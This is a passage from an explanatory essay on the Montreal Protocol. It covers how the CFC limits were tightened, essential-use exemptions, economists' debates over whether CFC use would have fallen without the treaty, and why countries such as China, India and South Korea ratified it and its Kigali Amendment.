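In five years, the parties replaced a promise to halve CFCs by 1998 with a promise to end them by 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties.

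The drafters had made the limits hard to weaken. In the 1987 text, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities in 1988, the 50% cut would go ahead unless two thirds of the parties, accounting for two thirds of all the parties' consumption, voted to stop it. Countries with just over a third of that consumption could therefore keep the cut in place. The London schedule also committed the parties to another review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule".

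Worrying findings about the atmosphere drove much of the change. Benedick explains that the models behind the 1987 treaty had predicted neither the Antarctic hole nor the ozone losses elsewhere. Chlorine in the stratosphere was at about three parts per billion and rising. Scientists now concluded that holding it steady would make the Antarctic loss permanent, and that it had to fall to two parts per billion or less.

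### Exemptions for essential uses

A government may hesitate to accept a limit of zero if it doesn't know whether every use has a substitute. The London schedule for halons therefore exempted essential uses "for which no adequate alternatives are available". The London schedule for CFCs had no such exemption, but the parties added one when they brought the deadline forward from 2000 to 1996. A country cannot exempt itself because the parties must agree that a use is essential. Asthma inhalers became the best-known exempted use.

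Without exemptions, one difficult use can delay the deadline for all the others. Suppose companies can replace 98% of the CFCs they use by 1996 but need until 2005 to replace the 2% in inhalers. Governments would have to either leave patients without medicine or let everybody use CFCs for nine more years. An exemption for inhalers lets them end the other uses in 1996.

The parties have since written much narrower exemptions. Developing countries must stop using HCFCs in 2030, except for an average of 2.5% of their baseline a year over the following ten years. They may use this allowance only to service existing cooling and fire-protection equipment, make rocket engines, and produce aerosols for treating burns.

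Victor says in Brookings' *Fixing the climate crisis will require local experimentation and solutions* (2022) that the parties tightened targets when the problem proved easier than expected and loosened them for uses that proved harder. For CFCs in industrialised countries, the parties moved the final deadline earlier, never later, and loosened the limits through exemptions.

### Why a small first step can be worth more than a large one

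The advantage of starting small is easiest to see when nobody knows what the full cut will cost. Suppose that ten countries each gain 10 units if all of them give up CFCs, or 5 if all of them go halfway. The first half costs each country 2 units. The second half will cost either 2 or 16, with equal odds, and nobody can tell which until companies have spent a few years working on substitutes. Each country's net gain depends on the treaty:

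| Treaty | Second half is cheap | Second half is expensive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full phase-out, fixed at the start | 6 | −8 | −1 |
| 50% cut, fixed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% cut, then a review | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Governments would reject the full phase-out, which loses 1 unit on average. They would accept a 50% cut, and a review makes the cut worth more because they phase out the rest only if doing so turns out to be cheap. The cut also helps them find out whether it is, because companies that have to replace half of their CFCs learn what it would take to replace the rest. Those companies don't have to pay for the same research twice.

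Free riding is still a problem. A country gains only half a unit from its own second step, so even at the low cost of 2 it would rather let the other nine take the step without it. If the cost fell below half a unit, each country would take the step whatever the others did. At any higher cost, the treaty still needs a trade ban or some other penalty to keep its members from free riding.

### Why companies revealed what they knew

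A company that shows it can manage without CFCs may face a stricter limit, so it has a reason to hold back research or keep quiet about the results. In 1979 the Rand Corporation and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences each studied how far the United States could cut its CFC use, drawing partly on industry surveys and interviews. Rand put the maximum cut at 25%, whatever the price, and the committee put it at 50%. Parson notes that supporters of larger cuts lacked the technical knowledge to prove the industry wrong.

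In an interview about his book, Barbera and Sabel (2023), in *Fixing the Climate*, Sabel explains how a regulator can break this silence. The regulator threatens a demanding limit and offers to tighten or relax it as evidence comes in. Each company then worries that a rival will get to the regulator first and shape the rule. With invented payoffs for two companies, the choice looks like this:

| | Rival keeps quiet | Rival shares what it knows |
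|---|---|---|
| Company keeps quiet | 4 | 0 |
| Company shares what it knows | 6 | 2 |

The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma that benefits the public, because both end up sharing what they know. The method depends on a believable threat of a new limit, because companies that expect none have little to gain by speaking first.

Sabel's main example is California's regulation of car emissions. Parson's account of the ozone treaty's technology panel describes less rivalry. Most of the panel's experts came from companies that used CFCs, and the organisers at first excluded CFC producers because negotiators distrusted them. The users already faced a 50% cut and expected a deeper one. American users had also stopped using CFCs in spray cans, so they had no easy cuts left. On the panel they could work on refrigerants, solvents or foams with experts from other companies, protected from antitrust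 law. Sellers of competing alternatives checked one another's claims, as did the users who would have to pay for a hasty change.

The panel often told governments that they could cut further and faster than they had thought, and it usually proved right or slightly too cautious. Users also had no CFC sales to protect. Benedick mentions that AT&T worked with a small Florida company on a citrus-based cleaner for circuit boards to replace CFC-113.

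Parson reports that when companies believed they could block further controls, they did not participate seriously and the panel's reports were weak. Experts also shared less information when a finding could determine whether a particular company's product succeeded or failed.

### Why governments accepted being bound by later votes

A country that joins an adjustable treaty does not know what it will eventually have to do. In the ten-country example, suppose one country is sure that the second half would cost it 16 units. Compared with having no treaty, it ends up 3 units better off if the treaty stops at the first step, but 8 units worse off if the others vote for the second. It would still prefer the treaty to none if it thought the chance of that vote was below about 27%.

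Several rules kept that risk low. The parties had to seek consensus first, and after the London Amendment took effect, neither rich nor poor countries could impose a limit on the other group. Exemptions covered uses that had no substitute, and developing countries had later deadlines and help with their costs. A country that found a new limit intolerable could withdraw, though it would face the trade bans. The possibility of a vote also made consensus easier to reach, because a single country could not hold up the rest by refusing to agree.

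### The same method applied to HFCs

By 2016, HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs in many products, and HFC use was growing by 10 to 15% a year. The treaty did not yet cover these greenhouse gases, so the parties needed an amendment. They adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, and it took effect in 2019.

| | Limits begin | Final limit, as a share of baseline |
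|---|---|---|
| Industrialised countries | 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 20% from 2045 |
| A smaller group of developing countries, including India | 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

This schedule also starts gently. Most developing countries only have to stay within their baseline until 2028 and then cut by 10%. The parties can tighten the limits by adjustment, as they did for CFCs.

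World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), an October briefing from the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat. Almost all parties had met their first targets. By mid-November, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, allAfrica reports.

The first targets were easy for most developing countries. Their baseline is their average HFC use in 2020 to 2022 plus 65% of their HCFC baseline. A country that averaged 100 units of HFCs a year in that period, and whose HCFC baseline was also 100, may use up to 165 a year. The fall in world use is better evidence than countries meeting these targets, although some countries may be using up stocks they built up in 2020 to 2022 to raise their later limits.

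### Did the adjustments cause the cuts or record them?

Companies were often ahead of the limits. World use of CFC-113 more than halved between 1988 and 1992, while the treaty only required industrialised countries to keep their total CFC use at the 1986 level. Before the London meeting, DuPont and Hoechst had both promised to stop making CFCs. Parson himself writes that private cuts stayed so far ahead of the regulations that the regulations almost seemed unnecessary. On this evidence, the parties may only have been writing down what companies had already found they could do.

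But companies also act on limits they expect. DuPont's research on substitutes had risen and fallen with the threat of regulation, so costs did not fall by themselves. Patent records give a more direct test of whether the treaty prompted the search for substitutes. Even if it did, a different treaty might have worked as well. Benedick thinks companies invested because they were certain the CFC market would shrink, and a fixed promise to end CFCs by 2000 would have given them that certainty too. But European governments, which had entered the talks wanting a freeze, would hardly have signed such a promise in 1987.

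Trade restrictions may also have contributed to the tightening. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015 and finds that those with more trade restrictions tend to have more amendments and attract more new members. One proposed reason is that restrictions strengthen companies that sell cleaner products, which then lobby for stricter rules. By the early 1990s, some companies that had fought the ozone treaty were lobbying to tighten it. The correlation could also arise because governments put both trade restrictions and later effort into the treaties they care about most. The paper also cites earlier research showing that treaties with amendment procedures change more often, but describes these procedures as enabling change more than causing it.

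That description fits the ozone treaty. If substitutes had stayed expensive, the parties would probably have stopped near 50%, and Victor grants that luck played some part. The adjustment procedure turned good news about substitutes, and bad news about the ozone layer, into obligations for every party within months. If the London limits on CFCs had needed ratification and spread only as fast as the London Amendment, 47 parties would still have been committed in 1997 to no more than the original 50% cut. The effect on actual use by then would have been smaller than one might expect from that number, because developing countries did not yet have to make any cuts.

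## Would CFC use have fallen without the treaty?

Companies often cut their CFC use faster than the limits required, so they might have cut it with no limits at all. If so, the trade bans, payments and votes matter less than their supporters think. The explanations lead to different expectations about a world without the treaty:

| Explanation | CFC use without the treaty | Evidence that would support it |
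|---|---|---|
| The United States gained by acting alone | Falls in rich countries with a lot to lose, keeps rising elsewhere | Countries cut before they had to, and richer ones cut more |
| Companies had an interest in substitutes | Falls wherever good substitutes are ready | Serious work on substitutes before 1987 |
| Trade bans or payments brought countries in | Keeps rising in the countries that joined because of them | Growing demand in poorer countries |
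| Limits were built to be tightened | Falls a little, then stalls when the easy cuts run out | Work on substitutes that takes off after 1987 |

Nobody can observe that world. Economists have looked for signs of it in what countries and companies did shortly before and after the treaty.

### Cuts that came before the obligation

The 1987 treaty did not require industrialised countries to cut CFCs below their 1986 level until 1993, yet many countries seemed to have made large cuts by 1989. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) asked whether countries appeared to have made these early cuts independently.

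In their model, each country divides its income between ordinary goods and protecting the ozone layer. It takes other countries' spending on protection as given, and it benefits from the total. Suppose there are three countries with incomes of 10, 8 and 3, and each tries to make its ordinary spending multiplied by the world's total spending on protection as large as possible. The Nash equilibrium is then:

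| Income | Spent on protection | Left for ordinary goods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

The two countries that contribute each keep 6 units and spend the rest on protection. Above 6 units, contributions rise linearly with income. Real countries also differ in how much they care about the ozone layer, which economists call a difference in tastes.

Murdoch and Sandler compared national incomes with the fall in CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989. Once they allowed for differences in tastes, the relation was nearly linear, and it became linear when they left out a few unusual countries. Political and civil freedoms also helped explain the size of the cuts. Latitude, which affects how much ozone a country stands to lose, had a weaker effect. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the cuts were consistent with a Nash equilibrium, in which each country does what is best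 for itself given what the others do.

In an earlier working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (1994), the same economists, Sandler and Murdoch, suggested more bluntly that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". They applied the same method to the Helsinki Protocol, a European treaty on sulphur pollution, and found that countries behaved differently there. They attributed this to geography, since sulphur falls more heavily on some countries than on others, while everyone shares the ozone layer.

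However, a straight line is weak evidence that countries acted alone. If a treaty made each of the three countries in the example spend half its income on protection, they would spend 5, 4 and 1.5, which also form a straight line when plotted against income. The timing of the cuts is better evidence. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) reports Murdoch and Sandler's observation that few countries had ratified the treaty by 1989, but those that hadn't had still cut their emissions by 41% on average. Murdoch and Sandler also pointed out that developing countries had cut by more than 45%, although the treaty required less of them.

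Swanson and Mason read the same facts as effects of the treaty. They argue that developing countries cut their use to get under the 0.3-kilogram ceiling, which would qualify them for later deadlines, and put off ratifying until they knew what financial help was on offer. The ceiling could explain cuts by a country near it, but China and India were far below it and gained nothing under this rule by using less.

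### How estimated data can produce a pattern

Both sides assumed that the cuts had happened. Wagner (2009), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, re-examined the data, which came from the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation. The institute had no measured emissions for most countries and had estimated them from other information. Wagner found that these estimates overstated the cuts compared with what governments reported to UNEP, and that the method of estimation seemed to have created the link with income.

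Suppose, for example, that a researcher knows only that three countries together used 100 units of CFCs in 1986 and 60 in 1989, and divides each total among them in proportion to their incomes.

| Share of income | True use, 1986 and 1989 | True cut | Estimated use, 1986 and 1989 | Estimated cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40, 40 | 0 | 50, 30 | 20 |
| 30% | 35, 5 | 30 | 30, 18 | 12 |
| 20% | 25, 15 | 10 | 20, 12 | 8 |

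The richest country cut nothing, but its estimated cut was the largest. Each percentage point of income goes with exactly 0.4 units of estimated cuts, whatever the three countries actually did. Using these estimates to test whether cuts rise with income would therefore only test the researcher's formula.

When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, the data rejected a positive straight-line relation between income and cuts.

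In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, Murdoch and Sandler (2009) disputed that the imputation had produced a perfect correlation. In defence of their data, they argued that governments must have responded to the institute's dataset, which was the information available at the time. They also warned that the UNEP figures could mislead, because the main producing countries probably stockpiled CFCs before switching their factories to substitutes. A country that bought 100 tonnes in 1989 and stored 40 of them would report consumption of 100 tonnes, although it had released at most 60.

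The point about stockpiles is reasonable, so the UNEP figures may understate some early cuts. The argument about contemporary information is weaker. What governments believed about other countries might explain the cuts they chose to make, but an imputed cut is not one that a government chose. Swanson and Mason also date the institute's compilations to 1990 and 1992, too late for officials to have used them when deciding on cuts before 1989.

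The exchange removes the main statistical support for the 1997 claim, but it does not show that countries were cooperating. Some may still have made cuts for their own reasons, even if the pattern of cuts had little to do with income. Even accurate figures for 1986 to 1989 would cover only the first cuts, which were the easiest to make.

### Did producers raise output to win a higher baseline?

Another problem with comparing use before and after 1987 is that companies and governments could see a treaty coming. If a country expects to have to halve its production, each extra tonne it makes in the baseline year lets it make half a tonne more every year after the cut.

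Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for signs of this in output of the two most common CFCs from 1958 to 1987. World output had fallen by about 3.5% a year between 1974 and 1982, then grew by about 6% a year from 1983, when negotiations were beginning. Because companies kept national figures confidential, the economists had to treat all producers outside the United States, mostly in Europe and Japan, as a single player. They then estimated how much each side's output rose for every extra tonne the other side made, allowing for incomes and the price of oil:

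| Extra tonnes for each tonne added by the other side | 1958–74 | 1975–82 | 1983–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Rest of the world | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.78 |

American producers became less inclined to match increases in foreign output, while foreign producers became more inclined to match increases in American output. Auffhammer and colleagues estimate that these changes added a net total of about 200,000 tonnes to CFC production before the treaty, roughly 1% of all the CFCs ever made.

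Their table is a reason for caution, because most of the change outside the United States came between the first and second periods, when nobody was negotiating limits. Only the rise from 1.69 to 1.78 coincided with the talks. The 200,000-tonne figure covers the whole change since the first period, so it includes the effects of the American aerosol ban and of foreign companies taking over markets that American companies had lost.

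Even if producers made all of the 200,000 tonnes to raise the baseline, this would explain only part of the growth. At the rates in the paper, output from 1983 to 1987 exceeded the 1982 level by a total of about 600,000 tonnes. Most of the increase probably came from ordinary demand for refrigeration and foam, so CFC use was rising again on its own just before the treaty. Any extra production for the baseline would also make the later cuts look larger than they were, since part of the fall would have been a return to normal output.

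### What companies patented

If good substitutes were ready before 1987, the treaty did little more than require companies to sell them. Sunstein leans towards this view, writing that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested this view by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 chemicals experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs.

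Patent counts for the 14 substitutes could have risen after 1987 just because chemical companies were patenting more of everything. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which industry uses in similar ways but which have nothing to do with ozone. The main comparison used the 28 pollutants whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty.

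| | Yearly average per substitute before the treaty | Extra per substitute per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patents (1988–92) | 5.4 | 21 |
| Articles (1988–95) | 2.2 | 13 |

Patents rose by almost 400%, and articles by more than 500%. But nearly 40% of the patents named several of the substitutes, so this method counted them more than once. In a second test, Dugoua counted each document once and compared the total with a weighted mix of pollutants that had closely matched it in earlier years. This more reliable test still found large increases, of about 135% for patents and 177% for articles.

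If companies had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until a treaty created a market, they should have rushed to patent them in the autumn of 1987, before their competitors did. Dugoua found no such rush in the monthly figures. Patenting rose gradually, and the difference from the comparison group became statistically clear in 1989. Of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after the treaty, 87% had never done so before, although the other 13% filed 57% of the patents. Within weeks of the treaty, DuPont and Allied, another American producer, filed some patents that other inventors later cited often, so they may have had a small head start.

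Chemists had known of many CFC substitutes for decades, but these were not yet products that a refrigerator maker could buy. The difficulty was in making them cheaply, testing whether they were toxic and redesigning equipment to use them. Patents on HFC-134a, one of the substitutes, rose from about one a year before the treaty to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990.

It is less certain that the treaty caused the increase. Scientists firmly linked the Antarctic hole to CFCs in March 1988, so the public might have turned against CFCs anyway. Dugoua checked this by looking at six substitutes used only where consumers never see them, such as in large industrial chillers. Patents rose for almost all of them too, so consumer pressure is an unlikely cause. But companies that feared strict national laws would also have looked for industrial substitutes. Dugoua's estimate includes the effects of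 the later amendments and the national laws that implemented them, and the United States might have passed a similar law without a treaty.

The delay between research and patents raises a similar doubt. Dugoua cites an earlier finding that energy patents followed changes in energy prices by 3.7 years on average. A delay that long would place the cause of the 1989 rise in patents in 1985, before the treaty and before DuPont restarted its research. But Dugoua suggests that some of the early patents may have needed only a few months of work. Patenting also kept growing while the parties were tightening the limits. The study is strong evidence that most of the work came after 1987, but weaker evidence that only a treaty could have prompted it.

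It also weakens one argument that countries would have acted anyway. Barrett wrote in 1994 that the treaty might have achieved little beyond what countries would have done on their own, because in his model every country joins only when cuts are cheap relative to their benefits. Dugoua replies that earlier cuts can lower costs. Ending CFC use looked too expensive in 1987, but the parties agreed to it three years later. A cut that a country would have made alone in 1990 may have been cheap only because the first limits had led companies to look for substitutes.

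### Cheap cuts and expensive ones

The clearest case of countries acting without a treaty is the ban on CFCs in spray cans, which the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden introduced around 1978. In 1980 the European Community promised to cap its production capacity and to reduce CFCs in aerosols by 30%. World output fell during these years, so some countries were willing to act before others were bound to.

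But CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in other products, since companies could switch to pumps or roll-ons. The number of patents on the 14 substitutes for foam, refrigeration and solvents barely changed. American industry blocked the EPA's 1980 plan for wider controls, and no country took costly action alone before 1987. Output then began to rise again as the remaining uses grew.

After 1987, the pressure to act alone would have been much greater. The United States faced a court deadline, and the EPA estimated that the benefits to the country of cutting CFCs would far exceed the costs. A German parliamentary commission wanted a 95% cut. These two countries would probably have restricted CFCs in much more than spray cans. It is harder to judge what other countries would have done, since British and French producers could have gained customers from any national ban. Benedick,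 the chief American negotiator, later told the Senate that the treaty had imposed substantial short-term costs to prevent dangers that were still speculative. He had an interest in describing his treaty as difficult, but governments that found the cuts easy would hardly have needed such long negotiations.

### Demand in poorer countries

The case that CFC use would have grown without a treaty is strongest for developing countries. Swanson and Mason tried to project this growth by estimating how CFC production changed as countries grew richer. They used figures for 29 countries from 1976 to 1988, when governments knew about the danger but had no treaty limits. They were looking for an environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution first rises with income and then falls.

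One study found that CFC production per person peaked at an income of about $16,000 per person in 1986 prices. Of the countries in its data, only the United States and Canada had passed that income by 1988. Brazil's income was about $4,200 per person and India's about $1,700. If incomes grew by 4% a year, Brazil would have taken about 34 years to reach $16,000 and India about 57.

Swanson and Mason extended the curve to 2050 and projected that, without the treaty, world production would be two to three times its 1988 level. The poorest group of countries would make over 75% of the total, up from less than 20%. The richest group would have stopped production on its own in about 2020, about 25 years after the treaty's deadline.

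This projection has the same weakness as the data Wagner criticised. Swanson and Mason did not have national production figures either, so they divided the world total according to how much each country made of two related chemicals, one of them the plastic PVC. They say their results were reasonable when checked against American and UNEP figures. But their estimates give Britain, the home of ICI, slightly less production per person than Brazil and about an eighth as much as West Germany. China is missing from the data, which would make the projected growth too small.

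The projection also assumes that governments would have kept acting as they did up to 1988. For most of that time, they did not know about the Antarctic ozone hole, and no good substitute was on sale. Without the treaty, there would still have been a hole and at least some research on substitutes, so growth would probably have been slower than projected.

Longden (2014), in *Going Forward by Looking Backwards on the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, studied CFC consumption in 67 countries from 1992 to 2008 and, after allowing for policy, found no tendency for consumption to rise and then fall as incomes grew. Countries reduced their use because of policies. By then, however, most of those policies came from the treaty, so the data cannot show when a developing country would have adopted its own.

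Even so, CFC use in China and India probably would not have fallen in the 1990s without an agreement, because demand for refrigerators was growing and substitutes still cost more. Cheaper substitutes developed for rich countries would eventually have reached both countries. Without a treaty, rich countries would most likely have made large cuts, but later and less completely than they did, while production in poorer countries grew for many years. That outcome would fit Sunstein's account of the United States, but it would not have saved the ozone layer.

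### Why one treaty cannot settle it

Measuring the treaty's effect would require a comparison with countries that faced the same danger and prices and had the same scientific evidence, but were unaffected by the treaty. The Montreal Protocol affected even the few countries that stayed outside it. Its trade bans limited what they could buy, and they could use substitutes that companies had developed for member countries.

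Another possible comparison is between chemicals that the parties added to the treaty at different times. If use of methyl chloroform had held steady until they added it in 1990 and then dropped, the limit would look like the cause. But companies knew that controls could spread to other chemicals and prepared for that. The parties also preferred to add chemicals that users could already replace, so use might have fallen anyway.

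Better records would narrow the range of answers. Accurate national emissions data for the 1980s would show which countries cut emissions before the limits applied. Company investment plans and cabinet papers could show what DuPont, ICI and their governments meant to do if the talks in Montreal failed. Even those plans would be an imperfect guide, because they depended on expectations about other countries, which a failed treaty would have changed.

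Economists cannot run a proper statistical test of the treaty's effect, because they have only one case for CFCs, in which the negotiators reached agreement. A test would need many similar treaties, some of which had failed for reasons unrelated to cost. Dugoua notes that in Benedick's account the outcome in Montreal was uncertain until the last minute, and that agreement was easier because Britain's turn in the presidency of the European Community had just ended. If chance of that kind had decided whether twenty similar treaties succeeded, economists could compare the pollution that followed in each case.

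## What made other countries join, and what keeps them compliant?

Rich countries might have given up most of their CFCs without a treaty, but that cannot explain why poorer countries accepted limits too. If trade bans brought them in, countries should have joined sooner if their trading partners already had. If payments brought them in, poor countries should have waited until donors offered money. And if each country followed its own interest, other countries' decisions should have had little effect on whether it joined.

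### The countries that joined first

*Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) tested whether countries reacted to one another, using data on whether each of 89 countries had ratified the protocol by 1990. Its probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no choice, let each country's choice depend on what the others did, giving more weight to countries it traded with more. If most of Canada's trade is with the United States, for example, the American decision gets most of the weight in Canada's case.

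When other countries ratify, a free rider should be less likely to do so, while a country afraid of losing trade should be more likely. Beron and colleagues rejected free riding as a motive for staying out. They also found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners, and concluded that most had decided whether to ratify without regard to what others did.

This result looks like support for Sunstein's view that countries followed their own interests, but it describes only the early joiners, who decided before most of the incentives applied. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa 2022), a survey of research on why countries ratify environmental treaties, points out that most countries had not yet ratified by the 1990 cut-off. At that point, the ban on importing CFCs from non-parties was less than a year old, the list of banned products did not exist,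 and the Multilateral Fund had not opened. China, India and South Korea all count as having stayed out.

### How much sooner others' membership brought countries in

Ulrich Wagner, the economist who had questioned the early emissions data, later studied ratification over a much longer period. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) treats ratification as a game in which governments repeatedly decide whether to join, while the net benefit of joining grows over time. A country joins when that benefit becomes positive, and other countries' membership can make this happen earlier or later.

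Suppose that three countries would join after 3, 5 and 7 years if they ignored one another, and that each country's net benefit grows by 1 unit a year. Membership by others could then change the dates like this:

| Year of joining | Others make no difference | Each earlier member adds 1 unit | Each earlier member takes away 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Country B | 5 | 4 | 6 |
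| Country C | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 6 |

A trade ban should make the countries' decisions what economists call strategic complements, meaning that each one encourages the next. But if further cuts are worth less once others have cut, free riding should make the decisions strategic substitutes, meaning that each one discourages the next.

Wagner studied the dates on which 140 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, up to 2015. According to Bellelli and colleagues, he found strong complementarity, meaning that ratification by some countries encouraged others to ratify. This sped up ratification by 12%, or 208 days, on average. Wagner considered trade, fairness, and reputation and links to other issues as possible reasons for this, and trade had the largest effect.

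The findings are compatible with those of Beron and colleagues if the first countries to join had their own reasons and later ones responded more to trade. But 208 days is a modest effect for a mechanism that is supposed to have made the whole treaty a tipping game. The effect may be small partly because of the model, in which the benefit of membership keeps rising, so a country that waits long enough will usually join whatever the others do. The estimate measures how much earlier countries joined because of one another, and is much less informative about how many would otherwise have stayed out for good.

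Trade ties can also influence countries in other ways, since countries that trade a lot tend to negotiate and share information a lot. The political economist Eric Neumayer, whose work Bellelli and colleagues summarise, compared six treaties and found that a country's imports and exports helped predict membership only in the three that restrict trade, including Montreal. They made no clear difference to membership of the Kyoto Protocol or the two treaties on biological diversity and genetically modified organisms. If trade ties worked mainly through negotiation and shared information, they should have mattered for those treaties as well.

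In a sample of 220 treaties and 162 countries, Spilker and Koubi found that countries were more likely to ratify treaties that gave developing countries financial or technical help. Bellelli and colleagues caution that most such large studies do not allow for unmeasured differences between countries or between treaties. Many also count countries as refusing regional treaties they could never have joined. Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, account for some differences between countries in a model that also lets countries leave a treaty, estimated from ratifications of global environmental treaties between 1980 and 2020. In their simulations, anything that makes membership more attractive as others join can bring in all countries sooner, but this does not establish how large the effect was for ozone.

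### South Korea, China and India

China and India wanted money before they would join. In 1989 China called for industrialised countries to pay for an international fund. At the 1990 London meeting, India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, argued that the countries that had damaged the ozone layer should pay for repairing it and share the technology for making substitutes.

India also had trade to lose. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* says that India had planned to expand both production and use of CFCs, but joined in 1992 because its potential market shrank as other countries joined and because of the promised payments. Years after joining, India nevertheless opposed a trade licensing system meant to stop smuggling, according to India Environment Portal's *Measure for measure*.

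South Korea, by contrast, had little to gain from the Fund. It qualified as an Article 5 country but has not taken the Fund's money. Its economy depended on exporting cars, refrigerators and electronics, many of which contained CFCs or were made with them, and its main customers were already in the treaty. In Brack's account, South Korea first expanded its own CFC production, then joined when it saw what exclusion from trade would cost.

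The dates fit these different motives. The Ozone Secretariat records that South Korea joined the original protocol in February 1992 but did not accept the London Amendment, which created the Fund, until December. China accepted the protocol and the amendment together, as did India. South Korea first removed the threat to its CFC trade, while China and India joined once the treaty included a promise of money.

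But these dates are too close together to prove much:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1990 | Parties' ban on importing CFCs from non-parties begins |
| June 1990 | Parties agree on the Fund in London |
| January 1991 | The Fund opens |
| June 1991 | China joins |
| February 1992 | South Korea joins |
| May 1992 | The list of products to ban takes effect |
| June 1992 | India joins |
| January 1993 | Developing countries that are parties must stop exporting CFCs to non-parties |

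If trade bans had begun in 1990 and money had come in 2000, researchers could have counted who joined in between. As it was, China and India faced both at once. Take the country in the earlier bargaining example, which needed at least $70 million to make joining worthwhile. Depending on how much trade it would lose by staying out, and how much money it was offered, four different stories are possible:

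| Trade loss avoided by joining ($ million) | Payment ($ million) | Joins with the ban alone? | Joins with the payment alone? | Joins with both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | No | No | Yes |
| 80 | 50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 40 | 80 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 80 | 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

We can observe only the last column, which is the same in every row. In the top row, the country would have refused either incentive by itself, so it makes no sense to ask which one deserves the credit. Ministers' statements don't settle which incentives mattered either, because a government that hopes to be paid has good reason to say that only money will persuade it, and little reason to admit that it fears a trade ban.

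UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, studied why India, South Korea and Thailand ratified the protocol. It treats trade measures and assistance as one package, in which trade measures press a country to comply and assistance makes it able to. The balance between them varies with a country's technology, markets and dependence on trade. The OECD also saw the two as working together.

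In 2015, shortly before the Paris climate agreement, India announced plans to double its coal production. Barrett told Inside Climate News that the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders". Other countries neither threatened India's trade nor offered to pay the difference in cost between coal and something cleaner. The contrast with the Montreal Protocol suggests that incentives were important for CFCs. But coal supplied much of India's electricity, so giving it up would have cost far more than giving up CFCs. The comparison also cannot show whether trade penalties or payments mattered more, because India faced no trade penalty and was offered no adequate payment.

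### A partial test from the Kigali Amendment

The 2016 Kigali Amendment on HFCs comes closer to separating the effect of trade restrictions from that of funding. Like the original treaty, it bans trade in the gases it covers with countries that have not accepted it, but this ban begins only on 1 January 2033. Funding was available much earlier, and a developing country generally had to ratify the amendment before the Multilateral Fund would pay for cutting its HFCs.

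A government that cared only about the ban could therefore have waited until about 2032. Most did not. A list by the trade news site Cooling Post shows that 147 parties had ratified by 19 January 2023, nearly ten years before the ban. China and India had both done so in 2021, earlier than the United States. The London Amendment makes a useful comparison, because its ban on importing the newly covered chemicals from non-parties was due within a year of its entry into force:

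| | London Amendment | Kigali Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | June 1990 | October 2016 |
| Import ban against non-parties | By August 1993 | January 2033 |
| Ratified after six to seven years | 116 of 163 parties (71%) | 147 of 198 (74%) |
| Ratified after nine to ten years | 136 of 170 (80%) | 176 of 198 (89%) |

Countries ratified the Kigali Amendment at least as quickly as the London Amendment, although Kigali's trade ban was much further in the future. This counts against the idea that an imminent ban is necessary for nearly every country to join.

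Ratification of the Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, is weaker evidence about CFCs. By 2016, when the amendment was adopted, countries had nearly thirty years' experience of the treaty, and most had an ozone office that knew how to prepare a ratification. Companies already sold substitutes for many uses of HFCs, and the first limits were generous. Also, a ban that is still years away can influence a company deciding whether to build a factory that will run for twenty years.

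South Korea, again without Fund money, ratified the Kigali Amendment in January 2023, a year before its first limit applied and ten years before the trade ban. So it needed neither a payment nor an immediate threat to join, although it may have wanted to protect its future access to HFC markets.

The 22 parties that had not ratified by November 2026, including Algeria, Iran, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, could strengthen the test. If most of them ratify in 2031 or 2032, the approaching ban will be a likely reason. If they ratify at a steady pace before then, or still have not ratified after 2033, the ban will look less important.

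Other trade agreements may also have helped. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, identified 44 regional trade agreements that require members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the protocol. Countries in these agreements ratified the protocol's earlier amendments faster, as did countries in regional trade agreements without such clauses. Governments may have ratified to protect the benefits of freer regional trade, which covers far more than refrigerants.

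### What happens when a member breaks its limits

Each party reports its production, imports and exports to the Ozone Secretariat every year. If the figures show a breach of the limits, the case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties. Another party can also raise a case, as can a country that has tried to comply and cannot. The committee looks for a solution that the country will accept, and then all the parties decide what to do.

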